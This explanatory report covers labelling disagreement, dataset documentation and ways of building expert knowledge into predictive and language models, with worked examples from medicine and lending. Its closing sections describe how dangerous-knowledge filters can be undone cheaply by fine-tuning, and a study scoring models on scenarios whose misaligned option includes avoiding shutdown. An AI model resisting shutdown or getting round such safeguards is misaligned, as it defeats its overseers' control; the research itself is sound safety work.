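The company should also calculate kappa separately for each group of users. If the nurses agree about messages in fluent English but not about messages in poor English, the model will learn less reliable answers for users who write in poor English. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because people can share a prejudice, as when interviewers with the same bias agree about job applicants.

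### When labellers really disagree

The 15 messages on which the nurses differed are worth reading one by one. Developers have usually treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) lists research that challenges this practice. In one study it cites, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more judgements.

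*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to separate several causes of disagreement between labellers in a task of the same kind. Some sentences were harder to label, and some labellers were stricter. Beyond that, certain pairs of labellers consistently agreed or disagreed, which suggests that they understood the task in different ways.

Disagreement is also common in the data used to fine-tune chatbots, where people choose the answer they prefer from several or score each one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

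Some labels will still be plain mistakes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that labellers can misread a text, and describes research that asked them to explain their answers so that others could tell mistakes from differences of view. The nurses could do the same. A nurse who explains that she missed the word "chest" made an error, but if she says she treats any chest pain in a person with diabetes as urgent, the doctors need to decide whether that should be the rule and add their decision to the instructions.

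Experts can't settle every disagreement in this way. Suppose a company is training a filter for abusive comments, and a fifth of its labellers belong to a minority who recognise a certain phrase as an insult. Nobody else does. If three labellers chosen at random vote on each comment, the chance that at least two of them recognise the insult is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority vote will therefore label about nine in ten of these comments as harmless, even though the people they insult recognise them as harmful. Adding more labellers in the same proportions makes this worse, because the vote then follows the majority group's view more closely.

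Methods that estimate each labeller's competence can have the same fault. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that they treat consensus as correct, and so may discard valid answers from minority groups. It proposes a statistical model that accounts for each labeller's group, to remove careless answers but keep real disagreement. A simpler precaution is to store every answer, not just the winning one, so that the team can return to the question later.

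Where an error could kill someone, the team may not want to decide labels by majority vote. The symptom-checker company could mark a message as urgent if any one of three nurses does. This would send more people to hospital needlessly, so the project's ethics reviewers should approve the rule.

### Giving engineers better data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) used a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers to compare the effect of work on the data with that of hiring careful engineers or reminding them about bias. Each engineer built a model to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data.

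The data came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s international survey of adult skills, which included a standardised test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. They also changed only the gender on some applications and checked whether the prediction changed.

| Condition | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
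| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and advice | Skewed | The reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

In their registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed data a "dataset of convenience" that matched stereotypes about mathematical ability and disadvantaged women. All the engineers had a reason to do well, since students earned grades and freelancers could win prizes for accuracy. The researchers also randomly varied the students' targets and the extra credit for beating those targets.

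In a study by Cowgill and colleagues, giving engineers representative data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to work an extra hour when good data lets them achieve more in it.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The average squared error of a set of predictions is the square of their bias plus their variance. Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and three engineers' models predict 230, 240 and 250. The average prediction is 20 points too low, which is the bias, and the average squared error is 467. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their models might predict 238, 240 and 242. The average squared error falls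 to 403, but the average prediction is still 20 points too low. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had dealt with the bias.

Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the advice may have been more skilled to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that everyone would benefit from understanding it. A team that wants engineers to use a correction method would probably do better to build it into their software or have a specialist apply it.

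The researchers found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities, or scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased models. Only about 5% of the engineers were black or Latino, so the experiment provided little evidence about those groups.

Errors were nevertheless correlated within groups, especially among men, so combining the models of a man and a woman improved predictions more than combining those of two men. If two models' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

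σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but 30% when it is 0.4. (These correlations are invented.) This is a practical reason to have a mixed team, but it doesn't justify expecting the women in the team to find the bias.

About 80% of the participants were in a university machine-learning bootcamp and did the task as homework, and the rest were freelancers. The bootcamp participants had 1.2 years of work experience on average. All participants did the same task over a short time, and none had to collect data. Some engineers were given representative data for free, whereas a company would have to weigh the cost of gathering such data against other remedies. Cowgill and colleagues say that their results may be specific to this setting.

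### Asking experts to guide synthetic data

If the hospital group can't get more records from the villages, it may be tempted to use software to generate new records with patterns similar to those in the existing ones. But the software can also produce records of patients who could not exist. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a patient recorded as obese with a body mass index under 18, which is underweight.

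Researchers built a tool around a model that predicts type 2 diabetes to see whether domain experts could prevent bias. The model was trained on 4,303 patient records and was 93% accurate. The tool shows which groups have few records and how accurate the model is for each group. The expert chooses which kinds of patient to add and how many, then corrects or deletes implausible records before retraining the model.

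The researchers asked 35 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers to use the tool for up to half an hour. Of these, 31 improved the balance between groups. The model's accuracy rose for 24 of them, by an average of 2.1%, and fell for none. An automatic search for the best balance between groups, with no expert involved, reached 93.8%, slightly below the experts' average.

Those who raised accuracy did not make more corrections than the others, but they focused more on diagnostic measurements, where the software seems to have made more mistakes. Doctors balanced the groups better than nurses and other staff did, apparently because they considered a wider range of measurements.

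When participants generated more records than there were real ones to copy from, the new records contained many anomalies and the original model did worse on them. The data's overall quality score also fell, mainly because more of the measurements rose and fell together. Participants could retrain the model several times and see its accuracy after each attempt, which may partly explain why nobody ended with a less accurate model than they started with.

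For the hospital group, this suggests generating at most a couple of hundred artificial patient records from the 200 real ones it has, and asking a doctor who works in the villages to check them. It should test the finished model only on real patients. If the 200 records come from villagers who could afford the journey to hospital, the generated records will describe similar people, and collecting new records with a mobile clinic would help more than generating them.

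### When more data does not help

All the engineers in the Cowgill experiment had a sound label, because a standardised test measured what they were trying to predict. More data can't correct a faulty label, such as the human ratings used to train the hiring program. Suppose villagers have four chronic conditions on average, but their records show only three because doctors have not diagnosed the rest. If the standard deviation is 2, an average from 100 records has a margin of error of about 0.4. With 10,000 records the margin shrinks to 0.04, but the average is still about three, so the team becomes more certain that villagers are healthier than they are.

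There is an exception when the labels are past human decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* argues that a model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them, but only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. If recruiters sometimes interviewed an unusual applicant more or less by chance, the records contain some evidence of how such applicants perform. In a field experiment with white-collar jobs, candidates chosen with help from machine learning were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer. The gains came from candidates, many of them non-traditional, whom recruiters had judged inconsistently as well as unfairly. If recruiters had rejected every such applicant, the program would have learned to do the same, however many records it was trained on.

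Before paying for more data, a team can check the label on a small sample. The hospital group could ask doctors to examine 100 randomly chosen patients from each area and compare their findings with the records. If more illness goes unrecorded in the villages than in the city, the money should go towards better diagnosis or a different label. If about the same amount goes unrecorded everywhere and the data has too few villagers, more village records will help.

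### Documenting the data

The people who train the model need to know all this, and they may work for another organisation. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, gives the most detailed guidance on what to write down. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* sets out the project's 29 recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. They used a version of the Delphi method that ended with a two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to pass.

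Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who create datasets. They should state:

- which groups the data include, and which are missing and why
- who recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, since it is best if patients report their own
- how much information is missing, and whether this differs between groups
- who chose the labels, and which labels carry a high risk of bias
- whether they changed any of the data or generated any artificially.

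The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test a system. They should decide in advance which groups might be at risk, with help from domain experts and people with relevant experience. They should then report how well the system works for each group and plan how to reduce any risk they find.

The recommendations don't prescribe a fixed list of characteristics, because caste, for instance, affects health in some countries but not others. Publishing details about individuals can also endanger them, for example where the law punishes people for their sexual orientation, so a dataset may have to give only totals for each group. If a team can't follow a recommendation, it should say so and explain why. This is realistic, but a team could comply with the guidance by listing faults it doesn't intend to fix.

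The recommendations have so far shown little sign of changing practice. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that medical regulators in Britain and Australia and a British research funder have acknowledged them, but that adoption still needs work and teams lack tools to implement them. Laws was one of the recommendations' lead authors, so she has no obvious reason to play down their success.

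In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined five formats for describing datasets, such as the Datasheet, a list of 56 questions. They broke the STANDING Together recommendations for dataset creators into 51 pieces of information. The best match, a health version of the Datasheet called the Healthsheet, covers 29 of them. Thirteen are missing from all five formats, including possible bias from the labelling process. The researchers found 254 datasets that used any of the formats, and only 18 of the completed documents described health data. Their searches ended in September 2024, before the full recommendations appeared in a journal, so a later search might find more.

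Many published studies of medical AI don't report the ethnicity or sex of the patients in their data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that about 84% gave no breakdown of their data by ethnicity and 31% gave none by gender. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 45.5% of 268 studies from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that only 3.6% of the regulatory files for commercial AI medical devices in the United States disclose race or ethnicity, so a hospital usually can't tell from these files whether a device was trained on patients like its own.

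Time is one obstacle. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset. A small team could start with a page that answers the most important questions, and write it during data collection, while people still remember the reasons for their choices. Such documents can also help readers choose between datasets. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, a datasheet for a collection of eye scans, explains that many similar collections cover only a few diseases and omit patients' age, sex and ethnicity. On its page, the hospital group would state that villagers make up 5% of the records but 15% of the people served, explain what the village doctors think the records miss, and warn against using the model in the villages until someone has tested it there.

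## Putting expert knowledge into a predictive model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

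The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew how to correct that error, but didn't know what other errors the networks might contain. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler formula, although its AUC (a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5) was 0.77 on one dataset, compared with 0.86 for the neural network.

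### Why accuracy tests missed the problem

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records predicts 5% for patients with asthma. The researchers test it on records they held back from training. The asthma patients in those records also had intensive care, so about 5% of them died and the prediction looks right. Correcting it to 20% would make the test result worse.

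The fix for child-welfare records was to train only on cases the agency had left alone. The same approach would probably fail here because hospitals sent home so few patients with asthma.

A clinician who reads the rule can find the fault by asking what the hospital does differently for these patients. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who can use it to forecast deaths under the care patients now receive. But it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

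Experts can put what they know into a model in several ways. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Method | What the expert decides | For asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs | Which facts the model may use | Leave asthma out |
| Drawing a causal diagram | What causes what, including how records come about | Show that asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers deaths |
| Restricting direction | Whether an input may raise or lower the score | Asthma may never lower the risk |
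| Editing by hand | How much an input adds to the score | Set asthma's effect to zero or higher |

### Choosing the inputs

Removing asthma from the model's inputs may not be enough. The pneumonia records have 46 inputs, including wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could attribute some of asthma's apparent benefit to those. Caruana and colleagues warn that the effects of the remaining inputs can change whenever a team removes one and retrains.

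Experts can also worsen a model by simplifying its inputs. In the 1990s project, doctors divided age and other measurements into bands that made clinical sense, such as 64–68 years. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on these bands instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. It seems better to ask doctors which inputs matter and to estimate the shape of each effect from the data.

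Deleting a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, as teams often do to make a model fair, doesn't guarantee fairness. The hospital software that underestimated black patients' needs never used race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains that other inputs, such as location, can stand in for the missing attribute. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a stricter method that also removes every input closely correlated with the attribute, but points out that group membership sometimes carries useful information. To decide what to remove, a team has to know why the attribute and the outcome are related.

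### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of named boxes joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. For a lender, part of it might be:

ethnicity → neighbourhood → loan score

Deleting ethnicity from the inputs leaves the arrow from neighbourhood to score, so the bias can remain.

Deletion can also make matters worse. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied models that predict bowel cancer partly from whether a patient's relatives have had it. Their argument gives a diagram with four arrows:

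- true family history → cancer
- true family history → recorded family history
- race → recorded family history
- race → cancer, for example through unequal access to screening.

Race affects how completely family history is recorded, because some patients know less about their relatives' illnesses and some doctors don't ask. Suppose 10% of both black and white patients have a family history, and the records show it for 80% of those white patients but only 40% of those black patients. Among patients with no recorded family history, 2.2% of white patients (2 of every 92) and 6.3% of black patients (6 of every 96) really have one. A model that can't use race has to treat the missing history as equally strong evidence of no family history in both groups.

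The real data came from 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Black participants had slightly more cancer than white participants, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no detectable difference for black participants. The model without race underestimated black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the higher predicted risk, up from 66.1%.

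The effect was larger in a study of breast cancer screening. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women. Of the black women screened every year who developed advanced cancer, the original model had put 75.3% at intermediate or high risk, while the model without race and ethnicity put only 47.5% there. The overall AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677, so a team that checked only the AUC would have missed the change.

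Keeping race in this model also puts 58.5% of all black women at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% without race. Most of these women will never develop advanced cancer, and some will have unnecessary scans and biopsies. The model with race also identifies fewer of the Asian women who do develop advanced cancer (6.1%, compared with 16.7% without race).

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, likewise found that including race improved predictions for minority patients. But Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the label itself is biased, as health spending was. Better records of family history would remove part of the reason for using race, and a diagram can help a team find that remedy by showing which arrow causes the problem.

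An expert may draw an arrow where there is no causal link, or leave one out where there is. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that explicit assumptions that others can test are still better than methods that fail silently. For example, a nurse who has never trained a model can look at the diagram and object to an arrow.

### Restricting the direction of an effect

A monotonic constraint is a rule that raising one input may never lower the score, or may never raise it, if all the other inputs stay the same. If *z* is the constrained input and *x* stands for all the others, a model *f* that may only rise with *z* must satisfy

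*f*(*x*, *z* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, every *z* and every δ > 0

Suppose a lender predicts default from how many months a borrower is behind on payments. The figures are invented.

| Months behind | Borrowers | Defaults | Rate in the data | Rate with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 55% |

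Without the constraint, a borrower two months behind could improve her score by missing another payment. The rate for three months comes from only 20 people and may be due to chance. A standard method called isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups that break the constraint and assigns both their combined rate, here 44 ÷ 80, or 55%.

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) uses monotonicity constraints for fairness. The constraints are meant to stop models penalising people for something good, and to favour the less fortunate when other things are equal. One example predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and admission-test scores. A neural network gave some students a lower score for better grades, even with over 19,000 training examples and only two inputs. An additive model with constraints on both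 inputs never did this, and its test accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the neural network.

They also ranked teachers' requests for donations, using 619,327 past projects. The constraints prevented the model from ranking a project lower because its school was poorer or because it would reach more pupils. In the model with 28 inputs, AUC stayed at 0.746. The largest advantage of a richer group of schools over a poorer one was already small without the constraints, and it fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points with them.

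This kind of constraint protects individuals but doesn't guarantee equal results for groups. Suppose one state funds 60% of its poorer schools and 50% of its richer ones, while a second funds 20% and 10%. Poorer schools do better in both states. But if 90% of the poorer schools are in the second state and 90% of the richer schools are in the first, the overall rates are 24% for poorer schools and 46% for richer ones. Wang and Gupta prove that a constraint still limits such gaps. If no set of circumstances is more than *C* times as common among richer schools as among poorer ones, the richer schools' average score can be at most *C* times the poorer schools' average. In this example *C* is 9, so the limit is very loose.

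Constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly, though the loss is sometimes larger. When Wang and Gupta constrained six inputs in a model of Taiwanese credit-card defaults, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, which they attribute to chance. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) tested constraints on the same data and four other credit datasets, using three popular programs. On the Taiwanese data, AUC fell by about 1% with every program, a statistically significant drop, so some of the loss Wang and Gupta found may have been real. AUC barely changed on the two largest datasets. It fell most, by 2–3%, on a dataset of Polish companies in which Koklev had constrained 41 of the 64 inputs.

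*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Even with 68,345 patients in the training data, predicted survival sometimes rose as the tumour's stage got worse. The researchers asked five clinicians which inputs should only ever raise or only ever lower survival, kept those on which most agreed, and arrived at nine constraints after discussing them with a specialist. The constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one when trained on 100 or 200 patients, and equally accurate when trained on more.

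Six clinicians then compared charts of how the constrained and unconstrained models had reached their predictions for 216 patients. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance, although they chose it more often when the charts differed more. Each chart showed only the five most important inputs, and the models in this test were trained on data from only 400 patients. Still, the result suggests that a team should ask clinicians for general rules before asking them to judge individual predictions.

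A constraint only partly fixes the asthma problem. If the data would give asthma a negative effect and the constraint forbids that, training will usually leave the effect at zero. Someone has to edit the model directly to make asthma raise the predicted risk.

### Editing a readable model

An expert can edit a model safely only if its parts are readable. In an additive model, the score is a sum of one curve per input:

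log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve showing how much one input adds or subtracts. Amsterdam's model for welfare checks was also additive. Some versions add curves for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues got an AUC of 0.854 from the basic form and 0.858 after adding curves for ten pairs. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and random forests, which are much less readable, reached 0.846.

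The model's baseline is about −2.2, and being 86 adds about 0.35. Suppose an 86-year-old patient has asthma, which subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure), and no other factor changes the score. An expert could leave the asthma term alone, remove it, or change it so that asthma raises the risk.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.5 | −2.35 | 8.7% |
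| Removed, 0 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Redrawn, +0.5 | −1.35 | 20.6% |

Because the model adds its terms together, changing this one leaves the others as they were.

Reading the curves also revealed unexpected problems. A history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, researchers missed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated these as normal and entered zero.

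*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit such curves on screen. A physician on the research team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that a fever in that range would not lower a child's predicted risk. For breathing rate, the team applied a monotonic constraint to a bumpy stretch of the curve. A straight line would have changed the curve more and erased a plateau that made medical sense, since children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe fast without having sepsis.

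The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which the predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100. They raised the risk beyond that age to the level for slightly younger patients, and accuracy dropped by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients in the sample. The edit affected only 28 patients, so even if it had made the model wrong about all of them, overall accuracy could have fallen by no more than 0.0056. Anyone who edits a curve should therefore check accuracy separately for the people the edit affects. Here they were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

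Experts may disagree about what to edit. Wang, Kale and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five still removed it, one because other inputs already covered experience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool keeps a history of edits and prompts users to confirm each one, which helps auditors but doesn't prevent bad edits.

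### Getting the rules from a language model

Interviewing experts takes time, and *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes it as accurate but hard to do on a large scale. Researchers have begun to ask language models instead. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) gives a language model a role such as cardiologist, describes the data, and asks how much each input should add to or subtract from the score. The researchers tried six language models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also included hints about the subject in the prompt, so some of the knowledge came from people.

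*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a language model to help draw causal diagrams. The model lists arrows that must appear and arrows that must not, with a short reason for each, and the researchers keep only those it suggests most consistently. This removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

Standard training software with built-in constraints also guarantees that a model will follow a rule, while asking a language model to obey the rule does not. In *Talking Trees* (2025), researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5 whether certain inputs should raise or lower the prediction, then had it build decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees followed these rules almost perfectly.

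A language model was probably trained on text about the asthma case, so a correct answer about that case would show little. It would be more useful to test the model on an unpublished fact about one hospital, such as which patients its staff send straight to intensive care. If the model can't supply that fact, the team still has to ask a nurse.

### When the expert is wrong

The main objection to constraints and edits is that they enforce a mistaken belief as firmly as a true one. During training, a model can learn to ignore a useless input, but no amount of data will overturn a constraint. The kidney equation contained a mistaken belief about race and muscle, and doctors used it for years.

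Experiments with deliberately wrong constraints show that testing catches some mistakes. Koklev reversed every constraint in one of the three programs, so a better credit score, for instance, could only raise the predicted risk of default. AUC fell by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the sensible constraints. Vallon and colleagues also reversed theirs, and the model did worse at every training set size.

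But these experiments reversed several constraints at once, and real mistakes may be subtler. The test also works poorly on small datasets. On a test set of only 300 German borrowers, Koklev's reversed constraints lowered AUC by 2.5%. That drop was not statistically significant, and it was hardly larger than the 2.3% drop from sensible constraints on the Polish data.

More seriously, accuracy tests favour whichever belief matches the records, so they would count against a doctor who corrected the asthma rule. A fall in accuracy therefore means that the expert's belief conflicts with the records, and somebody has to find out why. If a doctor says that intensive care explains the low death rate among patients with asthma, the team can check how many of them received it. If the expert can't suggest a reason that can be checked, the team should probably leave the input unconstrained, as Koklev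 did for inputs with mixed evidence.

Some constraints are value judgments rather than factual beliefs. "Never mark a student down for better grades" is a decision about how to treat people, so a loss of accuracy can't prove it wrong. Such a rule belongs in the project's ethical review, where the people it affects can argue about it.

Sometimes the records can't settle a factual question, and an experiment that could, such as withholding intensive care to see which patients die, would be unethical. The team then has to consider which mistake would do more harm. The physician who edited the sepsis model accepted more false alarms because a missed case could kill a child. Wang, Kale and colleagues consider false positives the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so they would give priority to lowering risk scores that are too high.

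## Putting expert knowledge into a language model

A doctor can redraw the asthma curve in an additive model because the model keeps each effect separate. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and none of them represents asthma alone, so experts have to influence it indirectly. They can do this at five points.

| Point of entry | What experts contribute | Who can use it |
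|---|---|---|
| Selecting pretraining text | Which material to leave out | The company that trains the model from scratch |
| Adding examples to the training text | Texts that show good judgement | The same company or, late in training, anyone with the model's files and enough computing power |
| Writing a behaviour document | What the model should do, and why | Anyone can put one in the model's instructions, but training on it requires the model's files |
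| Fine-tuning on expert judgements | Good answers, or choices between answers | Anyone with the model's files, or a customer whose supplier offers fine-tuning |
| Scoring with a rubric | Criteria for a good answer | Anyone |

If the symptom-checker company builds on another developer's model, it cannot choose the pretraining text and may not find out what the developer removed from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents that describe a released model, often omit how much data the developer filtered.

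### Leaving dangerous text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing a dangerous subject from a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), after removing biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. A gentler filter sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts. This filter removed only 4.96% of documents in that phase, keeping nearly half of those the keywords alone would have removed.

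The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when the prompt didn't list the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false facts about the subject, but this often raised its score.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and retrain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the filtered-out subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

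That is still not much protection in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

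Maiwald and colleagues also trained models on protein sequences instead of words, leaving out proteins from viruses. The omission made their largest model clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected its performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which cost between $47 and $79, restored its ability to predict them.

A developer can make a subject harder for a model to relearn by suppressing it as well as filtering it out of the training text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless test case. They alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. A supplier that suppressed a subject too broadly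 could therefore leave a health company with a model that is very hard to teach medicine.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A chatbot with a search tool could look up much of what its developer had removed.

### Why Moonshot's filter did so little

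In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data.

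The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). However, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count and which Kimi K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten. This result fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

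One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot AI removed the data late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company removed the data during reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the model still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Another likely reason is that Moonshot kept general coding tasks, and a model that can find a bug in order to fix it has some of the skill needed to exploit it. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but keeping the coding tasks would limit even a filter applied in pretraining.

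Filtering seems to work better on facts than on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), training only on the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%, measured after some harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may also need to have read about harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This is a reason to keep discussions of suicide in the symptom checker's training text, since some users will only hint at it.

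### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also train a model on text that shows the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with stories, articles and papers about AI systems. They asked whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly too. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tested each one on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning the AI pursued ends its developers did not intend, for example by avoiding shutdown.

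The researchers had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faced similar situations, and added them as about 1% of the training text. They had documents written to match the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
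|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model also improved on the textbook questions, which suggests that it learned more than the answers to particular questions. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The additions lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

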